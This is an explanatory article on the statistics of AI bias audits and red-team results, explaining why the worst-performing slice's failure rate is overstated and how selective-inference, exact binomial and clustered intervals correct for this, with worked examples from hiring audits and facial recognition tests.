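# Confidence intervals for the worst-performing slice found in an AI bias audit or red-team exercise

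## Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

A bias audit measures how often an AI system goes wrong for different groups of people. In a red-team exercise, testers try to make a system misbehave and record which kinds of input succeed. Either one tends to end with a headline figure, the highest failure rate among the groups or kinds of input tested. A careful report puts a confidence interval around that figure, a range that shows how far off it could be by chance. But the testers picked the figure because it was high, and a figure can be high partly through luck. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this selection. Selective inference, the branch of statistics for questions that the analyst chose after looking at the data, provides methods that do.

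### Two routes to a worst slice

An audit usually starts from a fixed set of test cases and sorts them into groups. New York City requires such an audit for software that screens job applicants. Under the city's rules (Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), the auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects in each race, ethnicity and sex category and compares it with the highest share. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Police National Database's face-search software on photographs of 401 volunteers and broke down its errors by gender, ethnicity and age.

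*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends reporting the worst group's result alongside the average, since it describes the people whom an error is most likely to harm. It also recommends that researchers choose the groups beforehand, based on the decision at stake rather than the data. This gets harder as the number of groups grows. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists worst-case subgroup performance among the usual metrics, but warns that the number of possible subgroups is exponential. In *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues asked language models to fill in questionnaires about 10,000 synthetic Indian personas with six identity attributes. They had 738 subgroups to test, counting only pairs of identities shared by at least 50 personas.

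A red team has no such list. Its members, who may be AI models, write prompts meant to draw out something harmful, see what gets through and try more of the same. Suppose that requests framed as fiction seem to work. The team writes more of them and reports that 18% produced a harmful answer, but nobody recorded how many other framings the team tried twice and dropped. Each prompt also depended on earlier answers, which causes further problems. Auditors and red teams both search and then report the highest number they found.

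### Rates, errors and intervals

A slice is a subset of the people or inputs in a test, such as women over 60 or questions in Tamil, defined by a rule for who or what belongs to it. Its failure rate is the share of cases in which the system does the harmful or wrong thing. The true rate covers the whole slice, including all the cases nobody tested, while the observed rate covers only the tested cases and will be somewhat above or below the true one. Auditors often report a gap instead of a rate; *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) defines a group's disparity as its average on some metric minus a target. If the target is a known number, everything below also applies to the gap.

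The standard error measures how much an observed rate typically differs from the true one. For a slice with n independent cases and a failure rate p, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Testing four times as many cases halves the standard error.

Take an invented audit, which will serve as the running example. It has 40 slices that do not overlap, with 200 cases in each. The worst slice, meaning the one with the highest observed failure rate, shows 36 failures, or 18%. The example comes in two variants:

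| | Worst slice | Second-worst slice |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 36 of 200 (18%) | 34 of 200 (17%) |
| Variant B | 36 of 200 (18%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

The standard error for the worst slice is the square root of 0.18 × 0.82 / 200, which is 2.7 percentage points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, because 95% of the area under a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre. The interval for this slice is therefore 12.7% to 23.3%.

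The "95%" describes how the method performs over many audits. If an auditor names one slice in advance and repeatedly tests it on fresh cases, about 95% of the resulting intervals will contain the true rate. This share is called the coverage. If the auditor instead waits to see which of 40 slices looks worst, the coverage is different. The textbook formula for rates only roughly achieves 95% coverage even for a slice named in advance, but that discrepancy is small compared with the effect of choosing the slice after seeing the results.

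### The winner's curse

The problem is called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. Bidders must guess an item's value, and whoever overestimates it the most tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites figures from a review of the subject. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. More bidders made the problem worse, with groups of six or seven losing money where groups of three or four still made some.

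In statistics, the winner's curse is the tendency of the largest of several noisy estimates to exceed the true value of what it estimates. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) explains it for a trial that compares several policies. Each policy's estimate is unbiased on its own, but a policy is more likely to win when the trial happens to overestimate its benefit. The winner's estimate therefore tends to be too high, and follow-up trials tend to find a smaller benefit. The same bias affects failure rates in an audit. A slice has the highest measured failure rate partly because the system does badly there and partly because the test cases drawn from it happened to be hard.

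We can calculate the size of this effect in the running example. Suppose the system's true failure rate is 12% in all 40 slices. Each slice's observed rate then has a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 2.3 percentage points, and the 40 observed rates scatter around 12% in roughly a bell curve. The largest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.16 standard errors above the centre, which here is about 5 points. The worst slice in a typical audit will therefore show a failure rate of around 17%, although its true rate is 12%.

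Even 36 failures in the worst slice would not be unusual. A single slice with a true failure rate of 12% has 36 or more failures in only 0.86% of tests (from the exact binomial formula), but with 40 such slices, at least one has 36 or more in 29% of audits.

The nominal 95% interval around the worst slice contains the true rate in about 36% of audits. It misses when the slice's observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors above the true rate of 12%. Each slice has a 0.975 probability of staying below that threshold, and the worst slice stays below it only if all 40 do, which has a probability of 0.975^40, or about 0.36. (The worst slice's observed rate could also be too low for the interval to contain 12%, but that practically never happens.)

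| Slices, all with a true rate of 12% | Average rate shown by the worst | Coverage of its "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3% | 95% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 78% |
| 40 | 17.0% | 36% |
| 100 | 17.8% | 8% |

With two equal slices, as in the first row, the interval for the worse one is too high about twice as often as the interval for a slice named in advance, but it is almost never too low, so overall coverage is about the same. The estimate is still biased upward. Andrews and colleagues also found reasonable coverage with two candidates and much lower coverage with ten or fifty.

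The 36% figure comes from a simplified calculation that fixes the standard error at 2.3 points. A real auditor doesn't know the true rate and has to compute the standard error from the observed one, so a slice that looks bad gets a wider interval. At an observed rate of 18%, the standard error is 2.7 points. Intervals computed this way miss the true rate when the worst slice has 35 or more failures, and the exact binomial calculation puts coverage at about 56%, which is higher than 36% but still far below 95%. The running example's interval, which starts at 12.7%, would be one of the misses if the true rate were 12%.

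### Many slices, small slices

Real slices are rarely the same size, and small ones are noisier. With 50 cases instead of 200, the standard error at a true rate of 12% doubles to 4.6 points, so a small slice could easily show 20% by chance. In the persona audit, the largest subgroup was more than twenty times the size of the smallest, and Rahul and colleagues point out that the small subgroups would determine any single cut-off. They add that among hundreds of subgroups, some will exceed any fixed threshold by chance. Ranking slices by observed rate therefore tends to put small groups at both the top and the bottom.

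Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested how this affects the summary figures that fairness software produces, such as the gap or ratio between the best and worst groups. They simulated 5,000 people split into between 5 and 150 equal groups. Every summary overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. So a model can seem to discriminate more by language than by age simply because the audit has 40 languages and 15 age bands. The New York comparison has a version of this problem built in, because its yardstick, the most selected category, is chosen for having the highest of several noisy rates.

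The simple bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing cases at random from the data and recomputing the result, doesn't help here. In another simulation, Lum and colleagues gave 100 groups the same true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. The plain 95% bootstrap interval for that variance contained zero in none of 1,000 runs. The observed rates already differ by chance, and redrawing treats those differences as real and adds more noise. Lum and colleagues' corrected interval contained the true variance at least 93% of the time in all four situations they simulated, but it measures the spread across groups and doesn't show how bad the worst one is.

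Selecting the most extreme result can bias estimates as badly in real data as in simulated data. When Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on matching gifts to charity, their corrected estimates for the best-performing offer fell below the lower end of its ordinary confidence interval.

### When the winner is clear

So far every slice has had the same true rate, which is the worst case for the ordinary interval. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) show how the interval's performance changes when one candidate's true value is well above the others. They simulated 100 candidates with one noisy measurement each, picked the highest and put an ordinary 90% interval around it, repeating this 2,000 times for each of three situations. If the common rate in an audit is 12% and the standard error is 2.3 points, a lead of 3.5 standard errors corresponds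 to a slice with a true rate of about 20%, and a lead of 7 corresponds to a true rate of about 28%.

| True lead of the best candidate | Coverage of the "90%" interval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85% |
| 3.5 standard errors | 77.9% |
| 7 standard errors | 88.8% |

The top figure is close to what the earlier arithmetic predicts. A 90% interval has a 5% chance of erring on the high side, so the chance that none of 100 independent intervals does is 0.95 to the 100th power, or 0.6%. The nominal 90% interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time.

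When the truly worst slice is 3.5 standard errors worse than the rest, it usually also has the worst measured result, and the interval's coverage is then adequate. But by calculation, one of the other 99 slices looks worst by chance in roughly 18% of runs. That slice's estimate has to be far above its true value, so its interval almost always misses that value. These cases account for most of the shortfall in coverage.

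At 7 standard errors, the same candidate would win in nearly every repetition, so the analyst might as well have named it in advance. Its estimate then has only the ordinary error of any measurement and needs little correction. Andrews and colleagues designed their intervals to shrink back to the conventional one in such cases. Studying business experiments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) similarly found in *Valuing Winners* that the uncorrected estimate did best of those they compared when the treatments differed a lot.

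In variant A of the running example, the top two slices are two failures apart, and a fresh set of cases could easily reverse their order. Their counts, 36 and 34, are also close to the top two counts that 40 slices with the same true rate of 12% would produce by chance, which average about 34 and 32. In variant B, the worst slice has twelve more failures than the next. Forty identical slices would seldom produce such a gap, so it's much more plausible that this slice really is worse, though a lead of 6 points between two noisy rates doesn't prove it. Yet the ordinary interval is 12.7% to 23.3% in both variants, because it uses only the worst slice's 36 failures in 200 cases. It ignores the other 39 slices, which provide the evidence about how much luck was involved.

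The police software is a real case in between. At one setting of the match threshold, the National Physical Laboratory found that 9.9% of searches with photographs of Black women returned a false match, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Asian men came next at 5.3%, and white men had no false matches. The laboratory judged that corrections for running many tests "were not needed". That is fairly safe for this figure, because there were only six combinations of ethnicity and gender, and only two had a realistic chance of showing the highest rate. If Black women and Asian men had the same true rate, picking the higher of the two results would overstate that rate by about 1.4 points on average. However, the laboratory chose this threshold because the groups visibly differed there, so the search was a bit wider than six combinations.

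The following year's test of a live camera system gave less certain results in places. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) compares the false alert rate of the "outlier" group, again Black women, with a limit of 1 in 1,000. At the most lenient of the three settings compared, the group's rate in the test was 10.2%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, and the next group's was 4.3%. At the strictest setting, only ten people had triggered any false alert. The laboratory projected a rate of 0.267% for Black women at that setting with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, with a standard error of 0.173 points. The verdict of "not equitable" at that setting depends on this estimate, which exceeds the limit by less than one standard error, before any allowance for having picked the highest of six groups. Black women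 also had the worst result in the earlier test, which is evidence against pure luck, but both tests used the same 401 volunteers, so an unlucky draw of faces could have affected both.

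## Choosing the quantity and the guarantee to report

Before putting an interval around the worst slice's 18%, an auditor has to decide which quantity the interval should contain and what the "95%" will refer to, since an interval can be right 95% of the time in several senses.

### Four questions behind one sentence

A reader might take "the worst slice has a failure rate of 18%" as a claim about that slice, about the highest true failure rate of any slice, or about whether the system is acceptable. Suppose that in variant A of the running example, the slice named in the report, with 36 failures, has a true rate of 14% and had an unlucky draw of cases. The runner-up, with 34 failures, has a true rate of 16%, and the other 38 slices are all at 10%. The developer has promised that no slice's failure rate will exceed 15%.

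| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the true rate of the slice named in the report? | 14% |
| What is the highest true rate of any slice? | 16% |
| Does any slice exceed the 15% limit? | Yes |
| Which slices exceed it? | Only the runner-up |

The system breaks the limit, but not in the named slice. An auditor would therefore be wrong to report a violation in that slice, and also wrong to retest it, find 14% and conclude that the promise was kept. In variant B, where one slice is clearly the worst, the first two answers are probably the same number.

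The observed 18% tends to overstate both the named slice's true rate and the highest true rate of any slice. It overstates the named slice's rate by more, because that rate can't exceed the highest one.

### What the 95% can refer to

p_k is the true rate of slice k, C_k is the interval around it, and S is the slice that the selection rule picks. The selection rule uses the data to choose which slice to report, such as the one with the highest observed rate. S can differ from one audit to the next because each audit draws different cases. α is the accepted error rate, which is 5% for a 95% interval. P is a probability and E is an average, both over repeated audits of the same system.

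| Guarantee | Formula |
|---|---|
| Unconditional coverage | P(p_S is in C_S) ≥ 1 − α |
| Conditional coverage | P(p_S is in C_S, given S = k) ≥ 1 − α, for every k |
| Simultaneous coverage | P(p_k is in C_k for all k at once) ≥ 1 − α |
| False coverage rate | E[V / max(R, 1)] ≤ α, where V of the R reported intervals miss |
| False discovery rate | E[F / max(L, 1)] ≤ α, where F of the L slices listed as over the limit are not |

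Both guarantees describe what would happen if the whole audit, including the search, were repeated many times, with an interval computed each time for the slice that came out worst. Unconditional coverage means that at least 95% of all these intervals would contain the true rate of the slice they describe. Conditional coverage means that at least 95% would do so among only the repetitions in which a particular slice came out worst, and that this holds for every slice that could come out worst.

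Simultaneous coverage means that all 40 intervals contain their true values in at least 95% of audits. The auditor can then pick a slice by any rule, and its interval will be right whenever all 40 are, so simultaneous coverage implies unconditional coverage.

The false coverage rate, which is for audits that report several slices, is the average share of reported intervals that miss the true value. The "max" only prevents division by zero when an audit reports nothing. If an audit always reports exactly one slice, the false coverage rate is one minus the unconditional coverage. If it always reports the five worst, a false coverage rate of 5% allows an average of 0.25 wrong intervals per audit, so up to one audit in four could contain a wrong interval.

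The false discovery rate is the average share of false entries in a list of slices declared over a limit. Goeman and Solari (2022) explain in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* that the same mistake can affect the two rates very differently. Suppose an audit reports intervals for 20 slices and declares two of them over the limit, one wrongly. Half of the declared violations are false, but only one in 20 of the reported slices has a false verdict.

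Unconditional coverage also requires a rule for ties. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) explains that the guarantee averages over which object is selected, so the researcher has to specify how a tie is resolved. If two slices had 36 failures each, the auditor would need to have decided beforehand which to report.

### Why conditional coverage is the stronger promise

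An interval with conditional coverage always has unconditional coverage as well. The proof takes three lines:

P(p_S is in C_S) = Σ_k P(p_S is in C_S, given S = k) × P(S = k)

≥ Σ_k (1 − α) × P(S = k)

= 1 − α

The first line groups the audits by which slice came out worst. The second uses conditional coverage within each group. The third holds because some slice always comes out worst, so the probabilities P(S = k) add up to 1.

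A simulation by Neufeld and colleagues shows that the reverse isn't true. One candidate had a true value of 4, the others had 0, and the measurements had a standard error of 1. They picked the highest measurement in each of 2,000 simulated datasets and compared ordinary 90% intervals with Bonferroni intervals, which are wide enough to cover all candidates at once.

| Share of 90% intervals containing the winner's true value | Bonferroni | Ordinary |
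|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| The best candidate won | 100% | 93.6% |
| Another candidate won | 81.1% | 0% |

The Bonferroni intervals' unconditional coverage was well above the guaranteed level. But judging by the figures, a wrong candidate won in about 9% of the datasets, and nearly all of the misses occurred in those datasets. The chance error in a wrong winner's estimate sometimes exceeds even the widened margin. The average doesn't show this because coverage was high in the other 91%.

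### Valid for this slice, or valid on average

Statisticians disagree about which of these guarantees an interval for a selected quantity should have. In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017) state their principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They illustrate it with researchers who take many measurements, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those more than 1 away from zero. In the usual test with a 5% error rate, a measurement is significant if it is more than 1.96 away from zero. Among the tested quantities whose true value is zero, this gives a false positive 16% of the time. Raising the threshold to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%.

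On this view, an auditor can't count the fact that a slice came out worst as evidence against it, because that fact is why the auditor is asking about the slice. The evidence has to come from the information left over after the selection.

Neufeld and colleagues argue for conditional coverage because someone who uses a Bonferroni interval is overconfident about the chosen policy's effect in exactly the cases where that policy isn't really the best. The same applies to an auditor who names the wrong slice as the worst. They add that unconditional coverage doesn't translate naturally into a p-value, because it averages over selections that would each involve testing a different hypothesis.

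Andrews and colleagues provide methods for both goals. Their conditional intervals are valid for the particular winner selected, while their hybrid intervals are shorter but valid only on average over the possible winners. Tijana Zrnic and William Fithian have also developed methods with average validity. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested one of these in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* and found that its coverage for the particular winner selected fell below the nominal rate. This doesn't contradict the method's guarantee, which covers only the average.

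The main reason to accept coverage that holds only on average is interval width. In *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, Hoff and Tokdar (2025) studied normally distributed measurements of several groups, with the highest one selected. They proved that any interval with exactly 95% conditional coverage, whatever the true values are, has an infinite average width. The extreme widths come from audits like variant A, in which the runner-up is so close that selection leaves very little information for the interval. An interval for a failure rate can't extend below zero, but its lower end can be zero, which makes that bound useless.

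The proof applies when the auditor uses the same measurements to select the slice and to compute its interval. It doesn't apply to a confirmation sample, which consists of cases not used to find the slice. An ordinary interval computed from those cases has conditional coverage and an ordinary width, but the auditor has to collect extra cases or search with fewer.

Average validity doesn't guarantee a shorter interval either. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on candidates with equal true values, adding random noise to each measurement before picking the highest. Intervals that achieved unconditional coverage by widening the ordinary interval equally in both directions were longer than a conditional alternative at every number of candidates and noise level tried. The widened interval is centred on an estimate that is too high, so it has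 to extend far below that estimate to cover the true value, and the equal extension above is wasted. Bakshi and colleagues likewise got shorter intervals than Zrnic and Fithian's method by randomizing the selection. But a randomized rule sometimes reports a slice other than the one with the highest observed rate, which an auditor may find hard to explain.

Goeman and Solari raise another objection to conditioning. They treat the selection and the test that follows as one procedure. A procedure that controls its error rate conditionally also controls it on average, so it is one of the unconditional procedures, and the best of those must be at least as powerful. In their simplest example, an analyst discards every p-value above a cutoff and divides the rest by that cutoff to correct for the selection. With a cutoff of 0.5, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at 5%. For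 a list of slices over a limit, their argument is a good reason to start from all the slices rather than condition on a shortlist. It is less persuasive for a single named slice, because it assumes that controlling the average error rate is enough, which advocates of conditioning deny.

### Matching the guarantee to the audit

Hoff and Tokdar give the example of a study that tests students in every school in a county to find an underperforming one. The county superintendent may care only about how often the intervals are right across whichever schools the study selects, but the staff of a selected school will care about how often the interval is right when the study selects *their* school. Bakshi and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine between the effect of drug A, which happened to win a trial, and the effect of whichever drug wins.

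Unconditional coverage is enough for a company that audits hundreds of models and uses the worst slice's rate to budget for repairs, because errors in either direction will partly cancel out over many audits. But a report that the system fails Tamil speakers 18% of the time may lead to a lawsuit or a costly repair for that group in particular, and the method's accuracy when it picks Bengali speakers won't help the people involved. Conditional coverage fits this purpose better, preferably with a confirmation sample. Neufeld and colleagues concede that conditioning can leave almost no power to detect anything, and that unconditional coverage may then be the more realistic goal.

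Conditional coverage is the only one of the two guarantees that makes sense when only one group could have been selected, because there are no other selections to average over. Hoff and Tokdar call this the "underdog" case, in which an analyst computes an interval for a new group only if it beats all the established ones. A red team does this if it has a standard set of attacks and reports a new attack only when it succeeds more often than all of them.

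Simultaneous coverage suits an audit whose readers will choose which slices to quote. If the auditor publishes a table of 40 slices, a journalist may quote the worst one and an advocacy group the one that concerns its members, and both can rely on the intervals they quote. Controlling the false discovery rate suits an engineering team that wants a list of slices to investigate and can tolerate occasional false positives. It gives little assurance about any one slice on the list, so it shouldn't be the basis for publicly accusing the system of bias against a single group.

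### Bounds in one direction

Many audits need only one end of an interval. A lower bound on the failure rate supports a finding of harm, while an upper bound supports a claim of adequacy. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe two corresponding tests in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. Their optimist presumes that a model is fair until the data show that it performs too badly for some group, while their pessimist presumes that it's unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group.

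A one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors from the observed rate instead of 1.96, because the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. For the worst slice in the running example, the unadjusted lower bound is 13.5% and the upper bound is 22.5%. If the limit is 15%, these bounds prove neither that the slice's true rate exceeds the limit nor that it is below it, so the verdict depends on whether the audit has to prove harm or adequacy. The auditor should decide this before seeing the results, since choosing the direction afterward is another form of selection.

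Searching through many slices reduces the lower bound's reliability much more than the upper bound's. If all 40 slices have a true rate of 12%, the worst slice's exact binomial lower bound will be above 12% in about 77% of audits. A finding of harm therefore needs a lower bound that is corrected for the search.

A claim of adequacy doesn't need an adjustment for multiple testing if the auditor computes an upper bound for every slice and reports the largest. The reported bound can fall below the worst slice's true rate only if that slice's own upper bound does, which happens in at most about 5% of audits no matter how many other slices there are. In the running example, all slices are the same size, so the slice with 36 failures has the largest upper bound, 22.5%. The auditor can say with 95% confidence, to the accuracy of the textbook formula, that no slice on the list has a true rate above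 22.5%. Himmelreich and colleagues set multiple testing aside for both of their tests, but only the optimist's test needs the adjustment.

The burden of proof matters even more with small slices. With a 15% limit on the failure rate, a slice with 3 failures in 20 cases has an upper bound of 28%, so an auditor who requires the upper bound to be within the limit couldn't approve the system, even though it might be good. An auditor who finds fault only when the lower bound exceeds the limit would rarely fault a slice this small, because that would take 7 failures in 20, an observed rate of 35%.

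### Ratios select twice

Some audits divide the worst group's failure rate by the best group's instead of comparing it with a fixed limit. Both groups are then selected by their observed rates. If all 40 slices have a true failure rate of 12%, the worst will typically show about 17% and the best about 7%, which gives a ratio of around 2.4 when the true ratio is 1.

New York City's hiring audits, which Local Law 144 requires, use a ratio of this kind. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defines it in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

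impact ratio = selection rate for a category / selection rate of the most selected category

A low ratio is bad for that category. The reference group depends on the data and is not fixed by the rule. Auditors repeat the calculation separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these.

In DCWP's worked example, white men have the highest selection rate of the 14 combined categories, at 52.2%, just ahead of Asian men at 52.0%. Native American women have the lowest ratio to that highest rate, at 0.789, because the tool selected 7 of 17. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90, and Black men would have had the lowest ratio, at 0.806. Selecting one more applicant would therefore change both which group has the lowest ratio and whether that ratio falls below 0.8, a long-standing rule-of-thumb threshold in US employment law.

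The reference group's rate can be just as unstable. DCWP's second example compares the shares of applicants whom a tool scores above the median for "culture fit". Hispanic men (16 applicants) and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men (4 applicants) tie for the highest share, 75%, which is the reference rate. If the fourth of those 4 men had also scored above the median, the reference rate would have been 100%. The ratio for Asian women, the lowest in the table, would then have dropped from 0.33 to 0.25 without any change in their own scores.

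The rule lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, but a percentage cutoff can't ensure that a group is large enough to measure. Auditors could exclude the 17 women in the first example, who are 0.7% of the applicants, but not the four men in the second, who are 2.4% of a much smaller pool.

An auditor can remove one of the two selections by naming the reference group before seeing the results, or by comparing each group with a fixed target. The official ratio has to use the most selected category as its reference, but the auditor may also publish a second ratio with a reference chosen in advance. Employers must publish the number of applicants and the rate for every category, so readers can calculate such a ratio themselves. The worst group is still selected from the results, so its rate needs one of the guarantees above.

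## Getting the interval for a single slice right

The methods that correct for selection all start from an interval or a standard error for each slice. If an auditor estimates a slice's standard error at 2.7 points when it is really 5, the corrected interval will also be too narrow. Such underestimates happen when a slice has few failures, its cases resemble each other, or the grader makes mistakes.

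### Few cases and rare failures

Slices shrink quickly as auditors combine attributes. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups from three yes-or-no attributes, a three-way gender category, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. If the running example's 8,000 cases were spread evenly over these subgroups, each would contain about three cases.

The ordinary interval, also called the Wald interval, assumes the observed rate follows a bell curve. For 1 failure in 50 cases, it runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. If a slice's true failure rate is 1%, a test of 200 cases will find no failures 13% of the time, and the interval will then miss the true rate.

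*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated language-model tests with 3 to 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for large samples. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The simulation drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so this average includes many middling rates, for which the bell curve works well, though it is less accurate for rare failures.

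The bell curve also fits worst far from its centre, and a correction for picking the worst of 40 slices depends on the small probabilities there. For a slice of 200 with a true failure rate of 12%, the bell curve puts the probability of 36 or more failures at 0.45%, about half the exact value of 0.86%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial probabilities instead. For k failures in n independent cases, its lower end p_L and upper end p_U satisfy two equations:

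P(k or more failures, if the true rate is p_L) = 2.5%

P(k or fewer failures, if the true rate is p_U) = 2.5%

A count of k or more would be too unlikely if the true rate were below p_L, and a count of k or fewer would be too unlikely if it were above p_U. The interval for 1 failure in 50 is 0.05% to 10.6%. For the running example's 36 in 200, it is 12.9% to 24.0%, compared with 12.7% to 23.3% from the ordinary formula. Coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is, and usually higher, because failure counts are whole numbers and the method rounds in the cautious direction.

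Bowyer and colleagues consider this interval too wide and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate. In the running example, it is 13.3% to 23.9%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail tests with fewer than 100 cases, and advises against the bootstrap at that size. But the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below 95%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports coverage as low as 89%, with 11 cases and a true rate of 95%. For a slice that an auditor will publicly name, the Clopper-Pearson guarantee seems worth the extra width, which is half a percentage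 point here.

If there are no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that answers none of them harmfully has an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on its rate of harmful answers. That may be reassuring for a common harm but not for a rare one, since a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

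Finding no failures in a small slice is even weaker evidence of a low failure rate. No failures in 20 cases gives an upper bound of 13.9%, about the same as the bound for 20 failures in 200. For 3 failures in 20, the exact upper bound is 34%, while the ordinary formula gave 28%.

### Cases that fail together

All these formulas assume independent cases. But auditors often produce test cases by filling in templates, and if the system handles one template badly, many of that template's variants will fail. Photographs of the same person and turns of the same conversation are similarly related. Statisticians call each group of related cases a cluster.

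Suppose a slice has n cases in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between two cases from the same cluster. The variance of the observed rate, which is the square of its standard error, adds up each case's own variance and the covariances between cases:

Var = [n × p(1 − p) + n(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p)] / n²

= p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The second term in the first line arises because each of the n cases has a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each of the m − 1 others in its cluster. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. With 25 cases per cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of n.

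If the worst slice in the running example consists of 8 templates with 25 variants each, its 200 cases carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.7 to 5.0 points, and the ordinary interval widens to between 8.2% and 27.8%. The winner's curse also gets worse. If all 40 slices were built this way and had a true rate of 12%, the worst observed rate would typically be about 21% instead of 17%, so an observed 18% would be unremarkable.

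Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of clustering on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large, so an auditor can't guess the size of the effect from the format. Miller's formula estimates it from the data and allows clusters of different sizes. In essence, it is

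SE = (1/n) × √[Σ_c (Σ_i (y_ic − ȳ))²]

where y_ic is 1 if case i in cluster c failed and 0 if it didn't, and ȳ is the slice's observed rate. If failures are concentrated in a few clusters, the deviations within each cluster add up instead of cancelling, which makes the standard error larger.

Clustering only affects a slice's interval if the slice contains several cases from the same cluster. Miller's third benchmark, MGSM, translates each maths question into many languages, and this clustering nearly doubled the standard error of the overall score. If an audit treated each language as a slice, each slice would contain only one version of each question, so its interval wouldn't need to be wider. But a hard question would raise the failure rates of many slices together.

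Another method is a bootstrap that redraws whole clusters. With 8 templates, the auditor draws 8 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all 25 cases from each one. The auditor repeats this a few thousand times and calculates the failure rate each time. The middle 95% of those rates form the interval. Redrawing individual cases would break up the clusters and produce an interval that is too narrow.

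Neither method is reliable with only 8 clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal 5% error rate give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, the only method with the right coverage was a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate. Kaur recommends similar models and warns against entering the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent cases. Writing more templates is better. With 100 templates of two variants each and the same correlation, the design effect would be only 1.1.

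### Prompts and responses

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often sample several responses. These responses also form a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that treating them as independent narrows the interval without changing the estimate, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

The right interval depends on whether the claim is about the tested prompts or about new ones. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a study of code-writing tests in which the interval from pooling all responses was about twice as wide as it should have been for the tested problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. For example, if a slice has 40 prompts with five responses to each, and every prompt either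 always fails or never does, repeating the test on the same prompts would give exactly the same failure rate. But the 200 responses would provide only as much evidence about new prompts as 40 observations.

An audit is used to estimate the slice's true rate, so it needs the interval for new prompts. To get this interval, Miller averages the responses to each prompt and calculates the standard error from those averages. Extra responses narrow the interval less than extra prompts do. In Miller's example, where the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a second response to each prompt reduces the variance by a third, while doubling the number of prompts would halve it.

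Some reports don't reveal which unit they counted. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023. Of 328 test prompts, 4 led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't say how many of them were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more for deployment, and it can't be recovered from the published numbers. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.22% of responses. (The unit can also be larger than a prompt: Kaur counts a whole campaign of adaptive red-teaming as one trial.)

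### When a model grades the answers

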